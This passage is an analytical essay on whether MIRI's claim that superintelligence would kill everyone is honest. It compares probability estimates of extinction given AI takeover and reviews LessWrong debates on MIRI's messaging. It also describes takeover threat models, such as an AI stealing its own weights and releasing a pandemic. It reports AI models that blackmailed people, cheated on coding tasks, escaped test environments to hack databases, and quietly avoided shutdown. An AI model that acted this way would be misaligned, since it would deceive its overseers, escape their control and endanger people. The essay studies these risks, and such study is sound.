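Brain scans are harder to classify. Suppose an AI scans everyone without asking, destroys their bodies and runs the scans as software in a pleasant simulated world. Greenblatt counts these people as dead only if they would object after thinking it over. By that standard, nobody would have died if they all came to accept their new lives, though many people would say everybody had. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought many religious people would prefer ordinary death to being digitised and perhaps traded to aliens. Another worried that an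 AI could manoeuvre people into choosing between death and a much more comfortable life as software, which would make their consent ambiguous.

Greenblatt replied that counting every scan made without consent as a death would not change his numbers much, because keeping people physically alive would take few extra resources. He agreed that someone whose scan the AI stores and never runs is dead.

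In a later comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad, from 25% to 35%. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25%, and said that uncertainty about what should count as extinction explained much of the change. If that 25% replaces his earlier 15% for industrial expansion, as the context suggests, his total rises to about a third.

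### Changing one number

A reader who replied to Greenblatt shared many of his intuitions but put the chance that AIs would care even "a little bit" at no more than 10–15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. Both estimates included cases where AIs would care because others rewarded them for it. The reader gave about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to a trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens.

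The reader defended the 1% by arguing that making an AI value humans for their own sake would require a lot of alignment work to go right. If that work had gone right, there would probably have been no takeover, so a takeover is evidence that the AI doesn't care about people. This is a good argument against assuming that an AI which has seized power would be as considerate as the AIs people use today. It is less convincing as an argument that the AI wouldn't care about people at all, since an AI could care slightly and still take over.

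Greenblatt's reasoning, as reconstructed above, can be written as a formula. If *m* is the chance that AIs have some motive to spare humans, then

P(extinction, given takeover) = 1 − [1 − 0.9 × (1 − *m*)] × 0.96 × 0.95

The expression in square brackets is the chance that humanity survives industrial expansion. The 0.9 allows for AIs that don't expand quickly, and the last two numbers are the chances of surviving hostile goals and the takeover itself. The table keeps everything else fixed, including the 35% of people who die on average when humanity survives.

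| Chance of any motive to spare humans | Extinction, given takeover | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 21% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 12.5% (middle of the reader's range) | 81% | 87% |
| 0% | 91% | 94% |

Changing this one number makes extinction about four times as likely. Replacing the 85% and then adding up the three causes the way Greenblatt does would wrongly give 88%, because it would count many worlds twice.

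Some other inputs also have to change. Greenblatt's 30% chance of a strong motive is too high if the chance of any motive is only 12.5%. A strong motive would also restrain an AI from killing people to win power, so without it the 4% and 5% are probably too low. But raising both to 20% only moves the answer from 81% to 86%, because industrial expansion has already killed everyone in most of these worlds.

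Under this formula, extinction becomes more likely than not when the chance that AIs have a motive to spare humans falls below about 50%. In his 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano said he could see getting down to 50% on whether AIs would care a bit, but not to 10%. The lowest figure he found reasonable is therefore roughly at that threshold.

Greenblatt's own later inputs are closer to that point than his 85% suggests. He put the chance that AIs would care enough by themselves at 35%, although elsewhere in the discussion he had put slight kindness above 50%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough of a reason at 75%, but only if the AIs care about such trades and nobody outbids the buyers who want humans alive. If those conditions were certain to hold, and the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be

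1 − (0.65 × 0.25) = 0.84

which is almost exactly his original 85%. If the conditions held only half the time (an invented figure), it would fall to 59%, and the chance of extinction would be about 42%. Greenblatt also agreed that the two motives are correlated. If humans turned out not to care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less kindness from AIs and fewer buyers. That makes it more likely that both motives are missing together.

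The commenter with the peaches and apples also disputed Greenblatt's 20% chance that a small motive fails, arguing that small motives fail by default. If they failed 80% of the time instead, the chance that a motive exists and is enough would be only 17% (85% × 20%). Greenblatt defines slight caring as setting aside a share of one's resources, which answers the objection to the 20%. But this definition makes the 85% chance that a motive exists harder to defend, since fewer AIs will have a motive of that kind.

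### Other people's estimates

Other researchers have given figures that look comparable but often answer a different question.

| Source | Figure | What it describes | Assumes a takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50% | Chance that billions of people die | Yes |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 20% | Chance of extinction | Yes |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 50% | Chance that over a billion people die or fare at least as badly | Yes |
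| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Under 50% | Chance of literal extinction | Not stated |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Over 50% | Chance of something comparably bad | Not stated |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 25% | Chance of extinction within 300 years | Yes |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 50% | Average share of living people who die | Yes |
| Levin, 2026 | 29% | Chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | No |
| Levin, 2026 | 89% | Average share of people who die | Yes |

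The estimates of 50% measure different things. Christiano's is the chance that at least a few billion people die. Greenblatt's 2024 estimate is the chance that at least one billion die, and his 2025 estimate is the average share of the population that dies. None of them is a 50% chance that everyone dies.

Kokotajlo gave his figures in the discussion of MIRI's strategy. Another participant guessed that he expected AIs to take over but probably leave humanity a very small part of the universe, and Kokotajlo agreed. He didn't say whether his "under 50%" assumed a takeover. If it was his overall estimate, his figure for extinction given takeover would be higher. For example, someone who thinks a takeover is 70% likely and extinction is 45% likely must think extinction is 64% likely if there is a takeover. His two figures from 2024 also suggest that the 70% he gave The Daily Show in 2026 fits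 "something similarly bad" better than "extinction", unless he had become much more pessimistic by then.

MIRI's staff have mostly estimated parts of this probability rather than the whole. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications there, thought there was about a 50% chance that AIs would not store any human brain-states in the long term. The other 50% is not a chance of survival, because stored scans may never be run again. If an AI did store them to trade later, he thought there was less than a 1% chance that it would meet interested aliens and that the trade would lead to a flourishing human civilisation. A comment from MIRI's side of the same discussion put the chance that humans get even a small future, on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, far below 10%. Together these comments imply that the chance of extinction given takeover is well above 90%, at least if being scanned and stored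 counts as death.

The newest figures are Levin's, from 2026. Besides his 29% for extinction or near-extinction, he gives an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These three cover every future, including those with no takeover. Levin doesn't say how he gets from them to 89% expected deaths given a takeover, but the arithmetic works if the first two groups are the takeovers and the middle group loses half its people on average:

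(29% + 8% × ½) ÷ 37% = 89%

On that reading, Levin would put the chance of extinction or near-extinction given takeover at 29 ÷ 37, or about 78%. This assumes that no takeovers occur in the 63% of futures in which hardly anyone dies. If AIs sometimes take over while killing few people, as Greenblatt thinks they might, the chance is lower than 78%. Levin also groups zoo-like captivity with extinction, while Greenblatt would count the captives as survivors.

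### Numbers without a track record

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) collects candidate reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work better than humans can). To Freitas-Groff's knowledge, nobody had tried this before, largely because such a system is "in a real sense unprecedented". These reference classes are even weaker guides to the chance of extinction given takeover, because that depends on what AIs would do after winning.

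Evidence will not settle the matter in time either. Kokotajlo remarked in 2024 that MIRI's theories of doom and the main alternatives make the same predictions until it is basically too late. He was talking about the whole case for doom, but the point applies more strongly here, because people who expect AIs to spare us after a takeover can agree with people who expect them to kill everyone about every event leading up to the takeover.

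The percentages also make some of the inputs look more certain than they are. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought Greenblatt's death toll was too low because an AI could start a nuclear war, which the commenter believed would kill most people or everyone. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than 25% of humanity. The commenter asked a chatbot, which roughly agreed with Greenblatt, and then conceded that his information came from a conversation in about 2017. Another reader said he never knew how seriously to take the percentages in posts like this, and doubted that anyone knows enough to give a number.

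Greenblatt's numbers help identify where people disagree, and they show that the argument depends mostly on whether AIs would have any motive to spare humans. But they are opinions, and several similar opinions are not much stronger evidence than one, because the people who hold them often draw on the same sources. Greenblatt and Christiano reason from many of the same thought experiments, and Greenblatt's notes link to earlier discussions of the question.

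The lack of evidence most weakens very confident estimates. The book's title implies a 95% chance of extinction given takeover. Greenblatt's formula gives that figure only if its allowance for AIs that don't expand quickly is removed and the chance of any motive to spare people is about 5% or less. Even the reader who gave 10–15% was less confident than that.

People who defend such confidence sometimes compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program so much better than any human that everyone knows it will win, though nobody can predict its moves. A critic in the discussion of MIRI's strategy asked what "win" would mean outside chess, since an AI could win by getting more resources than humans or by killing them all. The comparison may be a good reason to expect a superintelligence to beat humanity in a conflict, but it gives no reason to expect that everyone would die.

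## Whether the slogan is too certain that takeover will happen

Even if a takeover were sure to kill everyone, the book's title would be too strong unless a superintelligence would almost certainly take over. Some critics doubt that it would. They list things that might prevent a takeover and argue that Yudkowsky and Soares can't rule them all out, but they seldom claim to know that AI will be safe.

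### An estimate of 2.6%

In his review of the book, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, names five things that could prevent disaster. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the chances of failure to get a 2.6% chance that all five fail. He was still defending that figure in February 2026 in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates.

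| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

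Ordinary training here means roughly what companies already do, such as having people compare a model's answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer.

Adelstein's 2.6% estimate covers permanent disempowerment as well as death, so it is closer to a probability of takeover than to one of extinction. It rises to 2.9% if someone builds a superintelligence, whereas the book's title implies more than 95%. Adelstein still finds his figure appalling. He thinks it means a misaligned superintelligence is more likely to kill you than a car accident is, and he assigns about another 8% to similar disasters in which people misuse AI.

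### What the multiplication can hide

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accuses Adelstein of the multiple-stage fallacy, which Yudkowsky illustrates in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* with a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination, and concluded that Trump's overall chance was 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

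Yudkowsky argues that three habits lead people to underestimate an event's probability when they split it into stages. They don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough for how surprising it would be if the earlier ones had happened. They overlook other possible routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost any event look unlikely.

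The first habit could matter a lot here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, ordinary training and better methods each have a 95% chance of working, and if it is hard, each has a 45% chance. On average, each has a 70% chance, as in Adelstein's table. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods work drops to 49%. The chance that both fail is 15%, compared with 9% if the two failures were independent.

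Adelstein says he has allowed for this, because each of his figures already assumes that the earlier safeguards failed. Harms replies that Adelstein's reasons don't fit that assumption. Adelstein is optimistic about better methods partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning (training by reward), but the failure assumed in the previous row is largely a failure of reinforcement learning.

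Harms also thinks the 60% for near misses is far too high. An AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance, all of them would happen only about a third of the time. And he thinks the list leaves out some routes to disaster. A single rogue AI might hold humanity hostage with a biological weapon even if nearly all the others were aligned, or people might gradually hand over control because those who refused couldn't compete.

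Some of these complaints are easy to include in the calculation. Using 49% for better methods and 33% for near misses raises the total risk from 2.6% to about 7%. But for the risk to reach 95% once someone has built a superintelligence, each of the four remaining safeguards would have to fail almost 99% of the time.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is a sound method if the probabilities are right. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did it all the time. The reverse mistake is also possible. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing many separate routes to an event can make it look too likely. An incomplete list can also mislead in either direction. Adelstein estimates the risk by listing ways to survive, and *Estimating the probability of AI existential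 catastrophe* (2025), a commentary in a philosophy journal, warns that this method may overstate the risk if the list leaves some out.

The result depends more on the inputs than on the arithmetic. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, used a longer list of ways doom might be avoided and put the chance of doom at 42%. He gives only a 20% chance that aligning a superintelligence is a tractable problem, while Adelstein's two alignment rows combine to a 91% chance of success. Robins then lowered his 42% to 17% by giving 60% of the weight to superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Their median forecast was a 0.88% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. A year earlier, much the same steps had given him 37.5%, which he discounted to 3.4%. Most of the fivefold rise in his final figure came from the smaller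 discount.

### How sure the authors are

Harms also objects that Adelstein misreads the book. In his view, it argues that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, since nobody should become extremely confident about a wild and controversial topic from a single book. He adds that the authors' pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions without finding any.

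He also points out that some of Adelstein's hope comes from a possible ban on superintelligence, which is what MIRI wants. That is a fair criticism of the table's first row, because a world that bans superintelligence is not a counterexample to a claim about what happens if someone builds it.

The distinction between a claim and the confidence people should have in it is sound, but it doesn't answer the charge that Yudkowsky is overconfident. Harms accepts that critics can fairly make that charge, and guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without an alignment breakthrough. Yudkowsky prefers not to give numbers, but according to Kraus, he told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That forecast wasn't conditional on anyone building superintelligence, so it left almost no chance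 that even a ban would save Roose.

### Why alignment might work

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* covers the step where Adelstein and MIRI differ most in more detail. The post accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but finds no support for a probability above 98%, the figure it attributes to Yudkowsky.

The post focuses on the book's claim that an AI's goals may diverge from its training once it becomes powerful. Such an AI would have options it never had in training, such as replacing people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is, so nobody could have rewarded it for turning them down.

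The post offers two stories in which this goes well. In the first, the habit of following instructions carries over even to an AI with the power to do whatever it likes. Developers create AIs about as capable as the best human researchers and ask them to solve the rest of the problem. Ten thousand of them running at ten times human speed would do 25,000 researcher-years of work in three months. (Each would have had only two and a half years to think, which is a drawback if the problem needs long chains of ideas. The author admits this might matter.)

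The second story requires less trust. Developers start with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert a year. They ask it to build a system they can trust with two-year tasks, and that system builds the next one. No AI in the chain has to align anything much smarter than itself, and the first one never has to face a situation very different from its training.

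One commenter objected that both stories assume the problem is already solved. The AI models of the time still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where a computer can check for some kinds of cheating. It is much harder to check whether a proposed change to an AI will make it more obedient or help it escape oversight. The author answered that humans need to check only the first AI in the chain, which need not be much smarter than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and would by then be too dangerous to trust. Much of this disagreement depends on whether useful alignment research can be broken into year-long pieces of ordinary difficulty, and nobody has shown whether it can.

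The same commenter disputed the idea that an open question deserves a middling probability. The commenter's example was the last digit of 139!, the product of every whole number from 1 to 139. That digit must be 0, because one of the numbers is 10, but someone who hadn't noticed this might give each digit a one in ten chance. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has found reasoning of this kind about AI, which is hard to ignore once someone has explained it.

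Such reasoning could exist, but people who have studied Yudkowsky's case for years still reject it, whereas anyone can check the point about 139! in a few seconds. In an interview that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky says that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good by calculation) had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano. He meant that humans would be no better at judging alignment proposals from an AI, but the long dispute is also evidence that doom isn't an easy call.

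The book compares the difficulty of alignment to that of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Kraus also objects to this, because analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The book's comparison with evolution is imperfect too, since no engineer was there to pause evolution, test the results and change course.

Kraus's second question is whether a misaligned AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus reads the story partly as a list of steps that people could make harder, for example by tightening security at AI companies and biology labs or having cheap AI models watch the powerful ones for signs of malice. There might also be billions of other capable AIs by then, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect those to side with one another against us.

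The third question is how much the world will change before superintelligence arrives. In the Sable story, nobody does serious safety testing or passes meaningful regulation, and Kraus finds it implausible that so little would change. He also doubts there will be a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there must be a first such AI even if progress is slow, and that nobody can practice for its arrival under the same conditions. But if progress is slow, the last AI that people tested safely will closely resemble it, so the tests are more likely to be informative.

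### Predictions nobody can check yet

Matthew Barnett raised a different complaint in 2024, in the comments on MIRI's communications strategy. He put the chance of doom this century below 20% and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to be that confident should be able to make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, and he knew of no major prediction MIRI had made in twenty years that had come true.

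Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, developed this into an attack on the book. Their company, Mechanize, builds AI tools, so they have a stake in the answer. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence that AI has strange drives, including cases where models blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and his colleagues reply that humans do all of these things. They also compare the theory that AI is only pretending to be nice to the suspicion that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies means to poison the office. They think such a suspicion could be true, but that nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

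The comparison leaves out how much people already know about colleagues. Colleagues often bring cookies to work and very rarely poison them, but nobody has experience with AIs that could take over. A commenter on the essay added that an AI needn't be alien to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

Kokotajlo was answering Barnett when he remarked that rival theories make the same predictions until it is too late. He argued that a theory can be unfalsifiable only relative to a rival, so if no test can separate two theories, that counts equally against both. He suggested asking instead whether MIRI's people avoid specific predictions more than other thinkers do. He thought they avoided them less than the average intellectual, but that he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

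This is a good defence against the charge that MIRI's theory is false because nobody can test it, but it does little to justify near-certainty. If events so far fit both theories equally well, anyone who is 99% sure of one must get all of that confidence from the theoretical argument.

Harms doesn't expect current AIs to think about taking over, because training gives them no reward for it, but he does expect them to gather power and avoid shutdown in small ways. He expects the first real thoughts of takeover to sound benevolent, such as an AI thinking it needs to reach more people so that it can help them all. People can look for such thoughts, though an AI that only wanted to be helpful might sound much the same.

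Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an end state can be easier to foresee than the path to it. Their introduction, quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, uses the example of a melting ice cube. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will go, but "we know where almost all paths lead." Quirk objects that the comparison suggests the certainty of a natural law. Commenters on MIRI's strategy gave other examples, including a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when the atom will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour.

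Barnett called the principle a "cop-out" as applied to AI. He accepts that chemists can predict how a reaction will end without following every step, but they have strong theory and many past reactions to go on. Another commenter noted that even good long-range forecasts usually imply something about the time in between. A climate forecast for 2100 comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. The principle shows that MIRI could be justified in its confidence without being able to describe the path, but to establish that it is, MIRI would need an argument about AI as good as the physics of melting ice.

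### The incidents of 2026

By August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that they couldn't prevent their models from breaking out of test environments and causing harm. Robins describes these incidents, in which AIs did things they themselves admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases. Because of this, he lowered his estimate of the chance that greater intelligence brings moral goodness, from 30% to 15%. But the trouble had arrived gradually and people had paid attention, so he raised his estimate of the chance that humans would catch and stop a misaligned AI, from 20% to 30%.

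The incidents are evidence that ordinary training doesn't yet make AI safe. They are much weaker evidence that a stronger AI would try to take over, since an AI can break into a database to finish a task without wanting power over anyone. Robins left his estimate of the chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe at 25%.

The incidents also haven't tested Adelstein's hope that a near miss will lead people to shut AI down. He told Harms that the smallest event he had in mind was an AI committing a murder or running a long-standing criminal enterprise. The milder events of 2026 have prompted a limited response. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", which is much less than a ban. Harms expects that even a much worse shock, such as an attack with an AI-designed bioweapon, would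 probably lead governments to close civilian projects and race one another with their own.

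## Whether the phrase is honest shorthand

People often state as certain what they only think is very likely, and few would call it lying. A shopkeeper who says a parcel will arrive on Tuesday is leaving out a small chance that it won't. MIRI's defenders say "everyone dies" is the same kind of shorthand. Greenblatt thinks the chance MIRI leaves out is too large to omit.

The two sides debated this most fully in 2024, in the comments under MIRI's communications strategy on the forum LessWrong. Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, published the strategy on May 29.

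### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay close to respectable opinion and avoid losing credibility by being weird. She rejected the advice in MIRI's strategy, writing, "We are simply telling the truth as we know it," and gave three reasons.

The first was that other organisations already offer the diplomatic version. According to Duleba, many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but water the message down in public. One commenter similarly had the impression that many US policymakers had heard they should fear AI because of bioweapons but had not heard clear arguments about AI takeover.

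Her second reason was that audiences are numb to ordinary political speech and know when someone is manipulating them. Another commenter wasn't persuaded, because the experts who recommend careful wording presumably already know this.

Duleba said probably the most important reason was that a milder message would not work. She thought politicians would pass laws strong enough to shut down frontier AI only if they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human AI "will kill everyone, including their children".

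That is an argument for using whichever sentence gets the laws passed. It supports honesty only while MIRI believes the sentence, and it would give MIRI a motive to keep using it even if its staff came to doubt it. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* had described candour both as a way to get MIRI's ideas into public debate and as a good default, so MIRI's leaders evidently saw no conflict between the two.

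Jack Clark congratulated MIRI on describing its position clearly and directly, and said he would try to write something as blunt himself. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose work MIRI wants to stop. His praise doesn't answer Greenblatt's complaint, which was about accuracy, because a clear position can still be inaccurate.

### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt quoted Duleba's sentence about everyone and their children, and replied that extinction was less than 50% likely even if AIs took over. He added that, as far as he could tell, Yudkowsky and Soares did not believe the sentence either.

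His evidence came from Yudkowsky's and Soares's own writing. Yudkowsky said that he sometimes mentions the possibility of AIs storing people and selling them to aliens a billion years later. He thought this covered the hopes and fears that matter without raising ideas too weird for most people to reason about properly. Soares was somewhat persuaded that leaving out such possibilities could mislead people. He also wrote that he was not arguing with high confidence that humanity wouldn't get a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, and that he hadn't thought much about which was more likely.

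Soares explained that the survival of a few people made little difference to what he most wanted, which was to secure the resources of the universe for a good future. This is a longtermist view, which gives great moral weight to the very long-run future and the people who may live in it. On this view, a few survivors on one planet hardly change the size of the loss. But MIRI was also addressing politicians and the general public, and a parent may care a great deal whether their children die.

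Greenblatt said MIRI had made "AI kills everyone" a central message because it is "very linguistically nice". He said its leaders had published several posts arguing for the claim without answering the best objections, and had told people who raised those objections that they didn't consider the point very important. He asked MIRI to either change the wording or defend it properly.

His disagreement with MIRI is about people who stay alive. If AIs physically killed everybody and sold brain scans of some of them to aliens, he thought "killing all of us" would be a fair description, and MIRI need not mention the scans in its main message. By that standard, Yudkowsky's remark about aliens does little to undermine the phrase.

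In another discussion, Greenblatt explained his worry with a comparison. Suppose someone campaigns under the banner of stopping Vladimir Putin from killing everyone in the United States. If a listener asked whether the campaigner expects Putin to do that, an honest campaigner would say no, although it might be possible if Putin took over the world. The real aim is to keep Putin from gaining power that could lead to a catastrophic war, perhaps killing more than ten million people. The banner contains no false statement, but it misleads because people assume campaigners name themselves after something they expect.

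This is a good argument against using the phrase if you share Greenblatt's estimates. It doesn't apply to someone who is 95% sure that AI would kill everyone, because that person can honestly answer yes when the listener asks. Greenblatt was addressing a writer who had said that people worried about AI were unhappy about AI killing all humans. The writer accepted the argument and changed this to "the possibility of" AI killing all humans.

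### What MIRI and others replied

One commenter answered Greenblatt that extra detail would only make MIRI's message complicated and off-putting. The commenter said that most people don't care whether AIs kill everyone or keep a few alive "for arcane purposes", and didn't think they should. Because the arguments against extinction seemed at least as shaky as those for it, the commenter thought it was fair to round to "might quite possibly kill everyone". That may well be a fair summary, but Greenblatt had complained about a sentence in which Duleba wrote "will".

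Duleba didn't expect audiences to find the exotic possibilities reassuring. She could imagine covering aliens who buy brain scans in a longer document, but thought it a poor use of "weirdness points". She found it implausible that AIs would keep humans physically alive, because whatever an AI wanted, there would almost certainly be a better way to get it than running human body farms like those in *The Matrix*.

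A critic found this hard to reconcile with MIRI's strategy, because Duleba had just refused to preserve credibility by avoiding weirdness and was now leaving something out because it was weird. The critic also said that she had missed Christiano's argument, which did not depend on humans being useful to an AI. The critic added that a "straight shooter", as MIRI called itself, does not withhold information because the audience might reason badly about it.

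Both criticisms of Duleba's reply seem fair, but another participant supplied a better defence. If you told newcomers that AI will probably kill everyone, and then added that it may later run copies of them as pets for one day every billion years, they would still think the subject mattered. They would also wish you had spent less of the conversation on the pets. This argument is convincing about the pets, but much less so about a future in which most people live out their lives, which newcomers probably would want to hear about.

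A colleague of Duleba's agreed with her that AIs were unlikely to keep people physically alive, and called this the crux. The colleague wrote that MIRI's staff would not be comfortable saying that AI is going to kill everyone if they thought it likely that AI would leave even a few humans biologically alive.

In another comment, a writer on MIRI's side admitted that there was something odd about making so many arguments about extinction while caring even more about the long-run future, and had flagged this as an area where MIRI might slip into deceptive messaging. If MIRI came to expect that humans would survive but lose the universe, the writer wanted it to change its wording, even if that meant "sacrificing some punchiness". For the time being, though, the writer thought it extremely likely that every human would die by violence, and saw nothing wrong with emphasising that.

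This is a much stronger defence than saying that exceptions waste time. It ties the wording to what MIRI's staff believe, so they might have to change it in response to a good enough argument. But the commenter stated a confident belief without arguing for it. Greenblatt asked why the commenter was so sure, given how little it would take to spare humanity.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, argued that reasonable people who hear that AIs may keep some humans as brain scans, and perhaps treat them cruelly, will take this as equivalent to "everyone will be killed (or worse)" and regard the difference as nitpicking. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed because Greenblatt had a much better outcome in mind, in which humans might get a solar system or two and have decent lives. Someone else noted that "killed (or worse)" is a different claim from "killed".

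One later commenter noticed that much of this disagreement came from people meaning different things by the same words. When some people, perhaps including MIRI's staff, say that an AI "may not literally kill everyone", they picture human brain states stored on a hard drive to be sold. Others picture a violent coup that kills some share of humanity, after which everyone else lives a fairly normal life under AI surveillance. A longtermist might think the two outcomes about equally bad, but the commenter expected an average person to find the first far more alarming, and "not necessarily for bad reasons".

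On that view, "everyone dies" is fair shorthand for the hard-drive scenario, but not for one in which billions of people stay alive. Most of the replies defending MIRI addressed the hard-drive scenario. Greenblatt's objection was mainly about the living people, and the only way to answer it is to argue that their survival is very unlikely.

### How sure a speaker has to be

The participants proposed different standards for stating a forecast without qualification. One said that someone who thinks an event is 99.99% likely can reasonably say that it "will happen", provided they give their real estimate whenever the subject comes up. Greenblatt thought that anyone who put the chance above 75% could honestly say that a misaligned AI takeover will kill literally everyone.

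The MIRI commenter who wrote about punchiness would not feel comfortable saying that "on the default trajectory, AI is going to kill everyone" while thinking there was even a 10% chance that humans would get a small future somewhere. This defender of the phrase therefore holds it to a stricter standard than its critic, who would tolerate almost a 25% chance of survivors.

They were also judging different sentences. Greenblatt's sentence assumes that a takeover has happened, and the MIRI author's does not. This matters because doubts multiply. Take a speaker who is 75% sure that a superintelligence would take over and 75% sure that a takeover would kill everyone. Either statement is on the edge of what Greenblatt would allow, but the book's title combines them:

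0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56

That is only slightly above 50%. The speaker would need to be about 87% sure of each half to be 75% sure of the title, and about 95% sure of each half to be 90% sure of it.

None of these standards rests on evidence about what listeners infer from a flat statement. It also seems wrong to apply one standard to every statement, because exceptions matter more in some cases than in others. A forecaster who is 75% sure of rain can say that it will rain tomorrow, because carrying an umbrella unnecessarily is a small inconvenience. A doctor who is 75% sure that a patient will die should not say "you will die of this", because the patient would badly want to know about the 25% chance of survival. "Everyone dies" is more like the doctor's statement, so the comparison favours the MIRI author's stricter standard over Greenblatt's.

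Under either standard, whether someone can say the phrase honestly depends on their own estimate. Greenblatt's estimates, 20% and later 25%, are far below both standards, so it would be dishonest for him to say it. Someone whose estimate is 99% could say it honestly, though they might still be badly wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own views were harder to establish. Greenblatt doubted that they put the probability above 75%, partly because of conversations with Soares, but he accepted that the remarks he had quoted were not sufficient evidence. One of his opponents would have been very surprised if they put it below 75%. The MIRI author would have been surprised if Soares gave survival a 10% chance or more, but added that Soares could speak for himself.

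The two men have since denied in their book that the claim is hyperbole. Soares's "we tend to die" was softer, but on balance the evidence suggests that they mean what they say. Duleba apparently meant it too when he told a commenter that "we mostly just expect to die".

### Two tests for what a speaker leaves out

A sincere statement can still mislead people through what it omits. Greenblatt appealed to the onion test, a standard from *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*. The test compares a person or an institution to an onion, with a polite outer layer and franker layers underneath. Each layer may hide what is beneath it but should not mislead anyone about it. A speaker fails the test if listeners would be shocked to learn what the speaker had left out.

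In one of the post's examples, a speaker mentions wanting to share some unfiltered thoughts with colleagues later, then tells those colleagues that a man called Jake seems overconfident. The speaker at first kept the criticism private but made clear that there was more to say. Whether this kind of omission is honest also depends on what listeners expect, since nobody needs to be told what everyone already assumes. Speakers can easily misjudge this by overestimating how much other people know.

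One critic in the MIRI discussion thought that passing the onion test was not enough, because a clever arguer can say nothing false, leave out nothing surprising, and still select the evidence that pushes an audience towards a chosen decision. The critic wanted speakers to give their real reasons, and to aim to provide relevant information that people can combine with what they already know to decide better for themselves.

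Duleba's third argument for bluntness fits poorly with this, because she chose the message partly for the action it would motivate. MIRI's communications team replied that by "persuasive" it meant only using valid arguments on the points that most interest or concern the audience. That is compatible with informing people, as long as they also hear the valid arguments on the other side.

MIRI has a harder time meeting the requirement to give one's real reasons. A longtermist who warns parents about their children's deaths is giving a true reason that may not be the main one. The MIRI author who worried about deceptive messaging felt this tension and deliberately mentioned the long-run future in public fairly often, though not in every one-minute summary.

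### A slogan, a book and a briefing

A one-line slogan has the most excuse for leaving things out, because readers expect slogans to be short. They would hardly be shocked to learn that Yudkowsky was 99% sure, rather than certain, that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but they would rightly feel cheated if they found out that he privately expected half of humanity to survive.

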